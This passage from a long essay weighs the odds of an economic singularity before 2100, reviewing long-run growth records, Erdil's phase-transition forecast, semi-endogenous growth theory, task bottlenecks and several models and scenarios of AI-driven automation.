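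The case for counting in years is that some things take time however much the world produces. People need decades to grow up and learn a trade, and institutions often change only when one generation replaces another. The first jump, the spread of farming, may also have been caused by the end of the last ice age rather than by growth in output. These are reasons to doubt that the yearly chance of a jump rises fully in step with growth, but they hardly justify assuming that this chance has been constant since the Stone Age.

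Counting in doublings also gives more weight to recent history, some of which counts against another jump. According to the figures in Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, world output took 1,000 years to double after the year 0, but only 15 years in the doubling that ended in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took longer still. This half century without an acceleration is less than 1% of the 12,000-year record, but it covers more than two of the 18 doublings.

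The odds can depend as much on which jumps are counted as on how time is measured. In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon argues that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage, and that this amount changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. According to a review by The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, Philippon briefly suggests that such breaks might have a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of occurring each year. That would imply a 31 to 52 percent chance of another break by 2100, even with time measured in years. But these breaks are far smaller than Hanson's jumps, and the growth rate in Philippon's model fades toward zero between them, so another one would probably not be a singularity. The reviewer objects that a constant yearly chance does not fit the long record, in which breaks should become larger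 and more frequent.

The 16 percent figure is also very uncertain because it rests on one event. A standard 95 percent range for a rate estimated from a single event puts the chance by 2100 between about 0.5 and 63 percent. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that a forecaster cannot get a tiny probability from the rarity of past jumps without assuming that rarity should be measured in calendar years.

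The economy could also stop doubling. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that output has doubled only every 24 years since 1980, and that population may peak in about 30 years and then decline. If the economy shrank with it, innovation would nearly stop, perhaps for centuries. In Hanson's central case, the total innovation still to come before then is about what 73 more years of normal growth would bring, or three doublings' worth. The industrial era might then never reach 16 doublings, unless machines made up for the lost population first.

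### Erdil's phase transitions

Ege Erdil turned the count of doublings into a forecast in *Phase Transitions and AGI*, a 2022 essay for a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people in every area.) Erdil calls Hanson's modes phases, and assumes that a phase has the same chance of ending in each doubling of output. Nobody knows that chance, so Erdil starts with a standard prior that favors no particular value and updates it on the two completed phases, which lasted 8.9 and 7.5 doublings. Erdil then accounts for the industrial phase having already lasted about ten doublings.

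Erdil ran this as a computer simulation, but the result also has a simple formula. The two completed phases and the current one add up to 26.4 doublings, and the chance that the current phase lasts at least another *k* doublings is

(26.4 / (26.4 + *k*))²

The formula gives a 14 percent chance of a transition within the next two doublings of the economy, which is the figure Erdil reports. Growth of 3 percent a year would bring 3.2 doublings by 2100, which raises the chance to about 20 percent. The chance reaches 50 percent only after 11 doublings. Erdil also offers a rougher estimate, a constant 10 percent chance per doubling, which gives a 29 percent chance by 2100 and even odds after about seven doublings.

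These numbers depend heavily on the assumed distribution. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows a few phases to be extremely long. With it, the same data give only about a 7 percent chance by 2100, and the odds become even only after about 175 more doublings, when output would have grown by a factor with 53 digits. Erdil rejects this version because growth on that scale is probably physically impossible. That is a good reason to doubt the very long phases, but we can't tell from two data points which distribution is right for the next 75 years.

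Erdil uses the result mainly to argue against short timelines. AI development in 2022 seemed to favor a transition after two to five doublings. But to raise the chance of a transition within two doublings from 14 to 50 percent, a forecaster would need evidence about six times as likely if the transition is that close as if it is not. Erdil thought the evidence from AI progress up to then was far weaker than that.

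However, Erdil argues that the lack of any visible sign in the growth figures should not lower the odds for the next century, because past transitions gave less than half a doubling time of warning, which today would mean less than ten years. If a transition comes in the next hundred years, Erdil gives a 65 percent chance that AI will be the cause. The other 35 percent allows for something nobody can foresee, since in 1400 industry was not growing unusually fast and few people would have picked it as the next source of growth.

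### Are two jumps a pattern?

The most obvious objection is that there are only two jumps to learn from. Hanson sometimes lengthens the list to five eras by adding the growth of animal brains and of the universe, but this makes the pattern look worse. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson notes that the universe has barely doubled once, against 16 doublings for brains. Hanson's estimates of the jumps also vary. In the 2004 essay, each mode grows at least 150 times as fast as the one before, while the 2008 article puts the jump to industry at 60 times.

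One reader of Erdil's essay objected that the word "phase" implies an underlying law, when farming and industry may have been two unrelated events. Erdil agreed that the evidence was scant and denied having claimed a common cause. But Erdil replied that a forecaster needs some model, and that the usual assumption of steady growth fits the last few thousand years much worse. That is a reason not to be certain that growth will stay near 3 percent, though two cases are still weak evidence that another jump is due.

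A second objection is that the Industrial Revolution may not have been a jump. Another critic cited estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781, and by 2 percent from then until the early 1900s. Even the earlier rate doubles output in a little over a century, about ten times as fast as in most farming societies. Growth was still about 1 percent around 1781 and did not reach 3 percent until well into the 20th century. It is hard to say when in those five centuries the jump took place.

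Erdil first answered that industry reached different countries at different times, which would make even a sharp change look gradual in world totals, but accepted that this can't explain a gradual change within Britain. Erdil had dated the transition from the early 1600s to about 1815, partly because British income per person seemed to break from its trend in the mid-1600s. But that break may have been an effect of the English Civil War, and it does not appear in total output. Erdil conceded that the British figures were evidence for smoother growth and that the picture was less clear than it had seemed.

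Archaeology does not settle the matter either. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicts that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900, with no separate burst of creativity 50,000 years ago. Hanson cites supporting finds, including stone-tipped spears much older than archaeologists had expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with features of later farming villages. These finds count against an extra jump, but they would also be expected if growth had accelerated continuously.

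The third objection is that Hanson's preferred model has about eight adjustable numbers, so its close fit is weak evidence. The critic who raised the British figures had fitted such models to different populations, and found that the numbers changed completely from one population to another and that the models predicted the following century badly. Erdil thought five numbers would be enough, and pointed out that Roodman's hyperbolic model underestimates growth after 1820 and overestimates it after 1990, as expected if there had been a jump. But Erdil had no finished model to test against Roodman's, and conceded that Roodman's might well score better overall.

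Hanson and Erdil also assume that the industrial era will end with faster growth. The two earlier eras ended that way, but an era could also end with slower growth, as Hanson's argument about falling population implies. Christiano, who favors a base rate per doubling, says decades of slowing growth should raise the odds of stagnation. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is as likely as a jump should cut Erdil's 20 percent for 2100 to about 10 percent.

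## Do two centuries of steady growth count against it?

A sceptic would cut Erdil's odds by far more than half, giving most weight to the last two centuries, which have the best data and an economy much like today's. While US output per person grew by a steady 1.7 percent a year, Americans adopted railways, electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers. None of these raised the growth rate permanently, though each changed daily life. By Thorstad's figures, the best computer chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Over the same period, growth in output per person stayed at around 2 percent or a little less.

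In *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, Liu and McKibbin (2025) suggest that American growth may have stayed steady because a new general-purpose technology arrived every few decades. On this view, anyone who expects the next invention to bring a singularity has to explain why it would do so when electricity did not.

World growth has been much less steady. By Roodman's figures, gross world product grew by an average of 2.3 percent a year between 1820 and 2019. It grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s and about 3 percent a year in the 2010s. Slower population growth explains roughly one percentage point of that slowdown, and slower growth in output per person explains the rest, at least another point.

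Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, argues that this slowdown has no precedent when we measure time in doublings of output. The world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has roughly halved. In earlier history, apart from rare fluctuations, three doublings had always brought faster growth. Vinding thinks there is a real chance that growth peaked for good between 1960 and 1980, but does not call this the most likely outcome. That caution seems right, because the comparison relies on the same poor ancient data as the case for acceleration, and because part of the peak came from countries such as Japan that were catching up with richer ones and could not keep growing that fast.

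### The conventional forecast

The usual forecast for growth in 2100 mostly just adds growth in output per person to population growth. If output per person keeps growing by 1.7 percent a year, and population grows by 0.7 percent, as in the United Nations' high projection for 2100, world output grows by 2.4 percent, just within the conventional ceiling that Roodman gives. In the UN's main projection, population is falling by 2100, so world output would grow by less than 1.7 percent.

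This calculation assumes that the rest of the world will eventually grow like the United States. Catch-up growth fades as poorer countries get richer, but it may last longer than forecasters expect. Since 1960, output per person has risen nearly tenfold in upper-middle-income countries but hardly at all in low-income ones, which still have most of their catching up to do. Catch-up could keep world growth above the American rate for decades, but still far below 15 percent.

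Liu and McKibbin surveyed 22 long-term projections of the world economy, from institutions such as the World Bank, the OECD and Goldman Sachs. The studies generally agree that growth in output per person will keep slowing, because populations are aging, technology is improving more slowly, investment is weaker and education levels have stopped rising.

This agreement is weaker evidence against a singularity than it seems. Most of the studies calculate output from labor, capital, education and technology, and the forecaster chooses how fast technology improves in the leading countries. PwC, for example, assumes 1.5 percent a year for the United States, and one OECD model has every country converging to 1 percent. A model built this way cannot produce a singularity. Liu and McKibbin say that these baselines leave out major technological breakthroughs, which they think are likely but too uncertain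 to include. Only five of the 22 projections run to 2100.

In *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2022) instead used statistics, drawing on more than a century of data from 113 countries. They still found very wide uncertainty about growth over the next 100 years. So even a forecaster who expects the future to resemble the past should not be confident about growth through 2100.

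### Ideas are getting harder to find

Growth may slow further because each improvement in technology takes more work than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the number of researchers in various industries with the progress they made. Its best-known example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip density grew by a steady 35 percent a year, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had halved about every ten years.

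Chips are one of the mildest cases. There were about 21 doublings over the period, so each needed only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) summarizes the findings with a number, *β*, which is the percentage increase in researchers needed to keep progress equally fast after each 1 percent improvement in technology. It is about 0.2 for chips, 3 for the US economy as a whole, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. With a *β* of 3, the country needs eight times as many researchers to maintain its growth rate each time technology doubles.

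Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the study, questions whether percentage growth is the right benchmark. Doubling the transistors on a chip with 3,500 adds 3,500, while the doubling that reached 114 billion added 57 billion. Researchers have therefore become vastly more productive if their output is measured by the number of transistors added. But a singularity is a rise in the percentage growth rate, so percentages are the right measure here.

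Thorstad uses these findings to argue against an explosion in machine intelligence. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with machines would not remove the problem, because even a better angler would face a pond with fewer easy fish. Even mild diminishing returns become severe over many rounds of improvement.

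This argument applies only partly to the growth of output. Harder problems slow growth unless research effort rises fast enough to compensate. For most of the last century it did, and growth held steady. If research effort rose much faster, growth could speed up even though each idea took more work than the last. Roodman similarly argues that hyperbolic growth can accelerate under plausible assumptions despite falling returns to research. Thorstad acknowledges that Roodman's and Davidson's models already allow for diminishing returns.

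### Growth needs more and more researchers

Jones's theory of semi-endogenous growth explains what it would take for growth to continue. In this theory, technology comes from research within the economy, but its long-run pace depends on population growth, which the theory takes as given. The central equation is

growth rate of technology = *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

where *R* is the number of researchers and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent *λ* allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. As technology advances, *A*^*β* gets larger, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. To keep growth constant, *R*^*λ* has to rise as fast as *A*^*β*.

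A country can increase its number of researchers for a while by moving people out of other jobs, but not forever. In the long run, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, at a rate *n*. This gives

long-run growth in output per person = *γ* × *n*

where *γ* equals *λσ*/*β*, and *σ* measures how strongly better technology raises output. Jones uses a *γ* of about one third. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, output per person then grows by only 0.3 percent.

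Americans have done much better than this since the 1950s, and Jones estimates why.

| Source of US growth in output per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| A larger population | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Of the sources of growth, only population growth can continue indefinitely. Americans born in the 1880s spent about seven years in school and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but education levels have since stopped rising. The number of researchers in the OECD countries grew by 4.1 percent a year from 1981 to 2003, but by only 2.8 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. If the share of people in research also stopped rising, Jones's estimates imply that growth would fall halfway to its long-run rate in around a decade.

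Jones says these are back-of-the-envelope figures. Nobody has a firm estimate of the gain from better use of talent, and official statistics probably miss a lot of research. The world could also have many more researchers, since only one or two people in every thousand do research full time. Jones estimates that raising that number three- to sevenfold, with help from China, India and other countries, could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. Removing the barriers that keep women from becoming inventors could add up to another 0.3 points in the United States. Gains like these could delay the slowdown, perhaps past 2100, but they are far too small to cause a singularity.

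### What if the population shrinks?

The outlook is worse if population falls. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, notes that women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population constant without immigration. If the population shrinks at a steady rate, so does the number of researchers. New ideas then arrive so much more slowly over time that technology approaches a ceiling. Income per person eventually reaches

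today's income × (1 + *g* / (*γη*))^(*γ*/*λ*)

where *g* is the current growth rate of income per person and *η* is the rate at which the population shrinks. Suppose both are 1 percent a year. With *γ* at one third and *λ* at 1, the formula gives 4^(1/3), so people end up about 1.6 times as rich as today and stay there. Other plausible values raise this to about 1.9 times. Total output, meanwhile, eventually falls along with the population.

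A constant population, by contrast, would keep producing ideas, and living standards would rise without limit, although more and more slowly. The economy's long-run prospects therefore depend on whether families average slightly more or slightly fewer than two children.

*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a somewhat more hopeful model, in which productivity and output can outpace a shrinking population if research is effective enough. But output could outpace the population while still falling, as long as it fell more slowly.

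Falling population would do most of its damage to growth after 2100. The UN does not expect world population to peak until the 2080s, and in Jones's examples technology takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling. Population decline is a good reason to doubt that growth will last for centuries, but it matters less for the odds of a singularity before 2100.

### Is steady growth normal?

Anyone who expects growth to stay near 2 percent should have some reason why it will neither rise nor fall. Roodman argues that standard theory does not supply one, because the usual models assume steady progress in technology. If the economy produces its own technology, growth stays steady only if *B* in the hyperbolic equation is exactly zero. Growth accelerates if *B* is even slightly higher, and fades if it is slightly lower.

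Population is the best candidate for a natural source of steady growth, because living things multiply in proportion to their number. Jones gives the example of bacteria that double every 20 minutes and, if nothing stopped them, would match the mass of the earth within two days. But human populations have not grown steadily. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth in output per person hardly changed.

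Jones can reply that Americans use ideas from all over the world and that a growing share of people went into research. That explains how growth continued, but it makes the steadiness look partly like luck, because several temporary sources of growth happened to add up to about 2 percent a year, decade after decade.

Even the theory behind much of the sceptical case does not support steady growth. Jones expects growth to slow unless something changes. Roodman thinks the last two centuries could be a temporary break from acceleration or the start of a slowdown. The pattern of steady growth can still be a useful guide to the future without a good explanation. The lack of one should make forecasters less confident that growth will stay at 2 percent, but it is not evidence that growth will reach 30 percent.

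### The limits of physics

Steady growth also cannot last forever. Hanson, in a calculation quoted by Vinding, supposes that the world economy keeps doubling every 15 years for 10,000 years. Those 667 doublings would multiply output by about 10^200. Our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support an economy vastly larger than today's world economy. Holden Karnofsky makes the same argument with slower growth in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*. At 2 percent a year, output would grow by a factor of 10^70 in about 8,200 years.

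Energy use would reach its limits sooner. Vinding cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold every century. At that rate, people would need solar panels covering all the land on earth in less than 350 years, and the sun's entire output within 1,350 years. Vinding concludes that growth must fall close to zero fairly soon by the standards of a civilization that might last for a trillion years.

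Earlier predictions of limits to growth often failed because people found ways around the limits. Vinding reports this objection from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld and replies that those predictions rested on guesses about food and resources, which are much less certain than the laws of physics. Vinding allows for some chance that current physics is wrong, but the conclusion that growth at today's rate is temporary seems very hard to avoid.

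The fact that steady growth must eventually end is weak evidence about this century. At 3 percent a year, output in 2100 would be about nine times today's, and it would take some 5,500 years to grow by a factor of 10^70. If all we knew was that steady growth had to end at some point in those 5,500 years, with every year equally likely, the chance that it would end by 2100 would be about 1.3 percent. That figure includes the possibility that growth fades away instead of speeding up.

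Physical limits do not rule out a singularity before 2100 either. Ten years of 30 percent growth would make output about 14 times as large. Even if energy use rose as much, it would remain far below Murphy's limit for solar panels on land, which allows energy use to grow up to about 3,000-fold. Particular technologies may reach physical limits much earlier. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide, and that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s. But limits on one technology would not stop progress in everything else.

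Over thousands of years, growth of 2 or 3 percent a year is the exception, so steady growth needs explaining too, not only a change from it. The argument from physics is most useful for making this point.

### How much can 200 years tell us?

Two centuries of steady growth are evidence against a singularity, and we can roughly calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose a singularity has the same chance of starting every year. For each yearly rate, the table gives the chance of getting from 1820 to 2026 without one and the chance of one starting by 2100. The rates are only illustrations.

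| Chance per year | Chance of none from 1820 to 2026 | Chance of one by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 36% | 31% |
| 1% | 13% | 52% |
| 2% | 1.6% | 78% |

The record makes a 2 percent annual chance of a singularity very hard to believe, but it hardly counts against a 0.1 percent chance. A forecaster who at first found all four rates equally plausible would have started with a 42 percent chance of a singularity by 2100. The 206 years without one would lower this to about 19 percent. A forecaster who started with lower rates would end up with a lower estimate, but mostly because of those starting rates, since 206 years are too few to distinguish between very small annual chances.

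The calculation also assumes that the next 74 years will resemble the last 206 in the ways that matter. Under Jones's theory, they might not if AI can do research. With *γ* at one third, sustained growth of 15 percent a year in output per person would require the number of researchers to grow by 45 percent a year, doubling in less than two years. People cannot multiply that fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the same kind of theory to explain why past growth never became explosive: economic growth is proportional to population growth, which human biology limits. Since this theory predicts no singularity while people do all the research, two centuries without one are much weaker evidence about an economy in which AI could do research too.

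## Could AI restart the acceleration, and what could hold it back?

If AI systems could do research as well as people, Jones's main reason for expecting slow growth would disappear, because factories can build computers much faster than the number of human researchers can grow. Even Moll and Imas, who doubt that AI will bring double-digit growth soon, agree that standard growth theory doesn't rule it out.

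Economists still expect very different things from AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

### Growth without births

Davidson argues in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that Kremer's loop from ideas to output to people broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children, and that growth then stopped accelerating, as the theory predicts. AI could close the loop again. Better ideas would raise output, the extra output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would find more ideas. Davidson thinks we should expect this new loop to make growth accelerate by default, since the old one did.

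Davidson has another argument that, unlike that one, does not rely on the long record and its doubtful numbers. The standard models of the steady growth since 1900 also predict explosive growth if machines can fully replace workers. In those models, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are only so many people to run them. If the machines run themselves, this limit disappears.

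Round numbers from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show how strong the effect is. Suppose that every $100 of machines and buildings produces $40 of output a year, that a fifth of output goes into new capital, and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Investment is then $8 and wear is $5, so capital grows by 3 percent a year. In an economy run entirely by machines, output would grow at the same rate, even with no progress in technology. If better technology raised output to $100, investment would be $20 and growth would be 15 percent. At $175 of output, growth would be 30 percent. A single improvement in technology speeds up growth permanently in a fully automated economy, but only temporarily in one that needs workers.

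### When does research speed itself up?

The growth equation in Jones's theory comes from an idea production function, a formula for how many new ideas a given research effort yields. Leaving out a constant, it is

new ideas per year = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *R*^*λ*

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort, and *β* and *λ* again allow for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*.

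Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let *A* stand for the efficiency of the AI software. A program that needs half as much computing power can run as twice as many copies on the same hardware. Research effort therefore grows in step with *A*, even if nobody builds another computer. Ord shows what happens when *A* takes the place of *R* in the formula:

new ideas per year = *A*^(1 − *β*) × *A*^*λ* = *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

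growth rate of *A* = *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with *B* equal to *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is greater than *β*, each improvement speeds up the next and *A* becomes infinite at a finite date. If the two are equal, growth is steady. If *β* is greater, progress keeps slowing even though machines do all the research.

The two estimates of *β* from the previous section give opposite answers. If *λ* is 1, meaning no duplication, the *β* of 0.2 for computer chips implies that each doubling of *A* would take only 57 percent as long as the one before. Each doubling would instead cut the growth rate to a quarter with the *β* of 3 for the whole American economy. Neither estimate settles the question, because neither describes AI software. Someone who expects AI research to explode has to believe that it is more like chip design than like the economy as a whole.

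The condition is also stricter than necessary, because it holds hardware fixed. If AI could also build more hardware, research effort would grow faster than *A*, and growth could explode even if *β* were larger than *λ*. Ord adds that the formula covers only gains in efficiency. AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent, so the formula may give a lower bound.

An explosion is also harder because each trip around the loop takes time: someone has to train the new model or build the new chip factory. Ord calls this the generation time, and shows that *A* cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero. If a trip can never take less than, say, a month, there is no mathematical singularity, though progress could still be extremely fast.

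If the efficiency of AI exploded, output would not automatically explode too. People want meals, houses and medical care, and an AI system that becomes a thousand times more efficient does not produce a thousand times as much of these.

### Bottlenecks

How much the rest of the economy holds back the part that AI speeds up depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can use more of one thing in place of another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the price of one task falls by 10 percent relative to another, people use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the other, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. If the elasticity is above 1, they spend a larger share on it.

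Take an economy with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. If *x* and *y* are the amounts of each task, output is

2 / (1/*x* + 1/*y*)

Suppose output depends on two tasks, *x* and *y*, and equals 2/(1/*x* + 1/*y*). When both are 1, output is 1. If a machine makes ten times as much of *x*, output rises to 1.82. If *x* becomes free and unlimited, 1/*x* falls to zero and output only doubles, to 2. The same formula gives the average speed of a journey in two halves of equal distance. A driver who covers the first half instantly still has to drive the second, so the average speed can only double.

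Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output weak links, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. They derive a formula for any elasticity *σ* below 1. If some set of tasks makes up a share *s* of costs, making those tasks free and unlimited multiplies output by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | Output if *σ* = 0.3 | If *σ* = 0.5 | If *σ* = 0.75 |
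|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work, a third of the economy | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Perfect software would make the economy only 1 or 2 percent richer if the elasticity is 0.5 or less. But the bottom row shows that the gain depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists do not know well. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The Anthropic Institute's economists, whose scenarios appear below, use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above it. At 1 or above, the bottleneck disappears, and making a single task unlimited would make output infinite.

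The formula also assumes that nothing else changes. In the two-task economy, half the workers lose their jobs when *x* becomes free. If they all move to the other task, *y* doubles and output rises to 4 instead of 2. Bottlenecks are therefore much less severe where people can change jobs easily, but the gain still happens only once.

### How long would the weak links last?

Growth can continue if machines keep taking over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast machines have done this. There are no statistics on it, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when machines took over each one. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If machines had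 not taken on any new tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened.

Jones and Tonetti call this use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

They then simulate the future, with ideas improving the machines, machines taking over more tasks, and the extra output paying for more research. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be on the old trend. In another version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060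 unless some essential tasks always require people.

The fast version starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so the economy is not on that path yet. The slow version may underestimate AI because it uses the average pace of automation since 1950. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fast version is too slow. It cites a figure of 13 percent growth by 2040, apparently from another draft of the paper, and predicts at least 30 percent by then because it expects AI to take over tasks earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. The disagreement is mainly about timing, since both sides expect growth to speed up as the weak links disappear.

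Whether growth in the model eventually explodes depends on a number called Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back, through ideas and machines, into still more output. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate of

Φ*n* / (1 − Φ)

where *n* is population growth. Φ is 2.06 in the computer version and 0.95 in the private business version. With population growing by 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 means that growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, though extremely slowly. Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula that links Φ to the pace of automation. If that pace is half what ChatGPT estimated, the formula gives a Φ of about 0.57 and eventual growth of only 1.3 percent. The historical evidence is therefore compatible with both an explosion and business as usual.

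The model's long-run result also depends on whether machines take over the last few percent of tasks. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Growth explodes if machines eventually do everything, but if people keep 3 percent, it eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at their own work. In the private business version, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so an economist could not tell from this century's growth figures which path the economy was on.

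Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. Jones adds that weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner, because someone who breaks one link, for example by hacking the financial system, can badly damage the whole chain.

### Learning from the work itself

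A shortage of training data might also slow automation. The internet contains plenty of text, but much less about how a particular law firm prepares a case or how a nurse calms a frightened patient. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which this kind of data is a by-product of doing the work. More work produces more data, which lets machines do more of the work, and the data never wear out.

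If the amount of capital is fixed, this process starts fast and then slows. The share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. In the simplest case, going from 20 to 10 percent takes as long as all the time before it, and going from 10 to 5 percent takes twice as long as going from 20 to 10. People keep many of these tasks even when machines could do them, because computing power is too expensive to use on work that machines do badly.

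If the economy can also build more capital, output instead becomes infinite in finite time, even if tasks are strong complements, extra data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. Wages eventually stop rising because workers produce the data used to train the machines that replace them.

Bottlenecks work differently in Farboodi and colleagues' model than in Jones and Tonetti's. If every task is essential, the economy has to keep doing a lot of the work that machines are bad at, and that work generates the data machines need to improve at it. The bottlenecks therefore help to remove themselves, which is a good reason to doubt that a scarce task will stay scarce forever. But Farboodi and colleagues prove only that the explosion comes at some finite date, which could be long after 2100. Their model also lets machines keep improving as data accumulate, so we cannot use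 it to judge whether some tasks will always need a person.

### Three scenarios from an AI company

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives three scenarios for the American economy, but no probabilities for them, and looks only to 2030. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year.

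| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

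The first three rows largely determine how much AI raises productivity, because the model multiplies them together. Each assumption in the extreme scenario is at most about four times its modest counterpart, but the total productivity gain is nearly 20 times as large. An older dispute has a similar explanation, because the two sides put different inputs into the same multiplication formula. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 0.68.

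The extreme scenario also assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people as it takes over existing ones. In the modest scenario, one new task appears for every two that AI takes over.

These scenarios come from the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. The company's economics team built the model, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* Anton Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Jones, whose work supplies much of the case for slow growth, became a paid Anthropic employee on 30 June 2026 while on leave from Stanford, according to an author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of a journal article by Jones. A company that sells AI has an interest in people believing that AI will transform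 the economy. But the paper presenting the scenarios states its assumptions openly, and several hold growth down.

The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. It also leaves out most of the feedback from research to automation, so Korinek and colleagues say it cannot produce a mathematical singularity. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent higher than it would be without AI. Nearly all of the extra growth comes from firms using AI for work people do now, rather than from research.

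Growth from this source cannot last. In the model, AI can affect at most the 62 percent of work that is cognitive, and adoption cannot grow further once firms use AI for all of that work. As AI use approaches these limits, the tasks that still need people increasingly limit output. The extreme scenario produces one year of 15 percent growth in one country, and turning that into a singularity would require robots or much faster research.

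### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that the capabilities of AI are exploding and will keep doing so. They argue that double-digit growth in rich countries within 10 to 15 years would still require five assumptions to hold at once:

1. Machines take over work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever machines produce, so messy jobs, personal relationships and scarce physical inputs do not become bottlenecks.
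3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

They think it unlikely that all of these will hold, and consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though still massive. They add that the uncertainty is enormous.

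The assumption about spending is the bottleneck argument in another form. GDP growth is roughly an average of growth across all goods and services, weighted by how much people spend on each. If machines increase the supply of some goods by 50 percent a year and people spend a tenth of their money on them, those goods add about 5 percentage points to growth. If the goods become so cheap that people spend only a fiftieth of their money on them, the goods add 1 point. People might spend the rest on nannies, live music or houses with a sea view, and output of these would grow slowly however good AI became.

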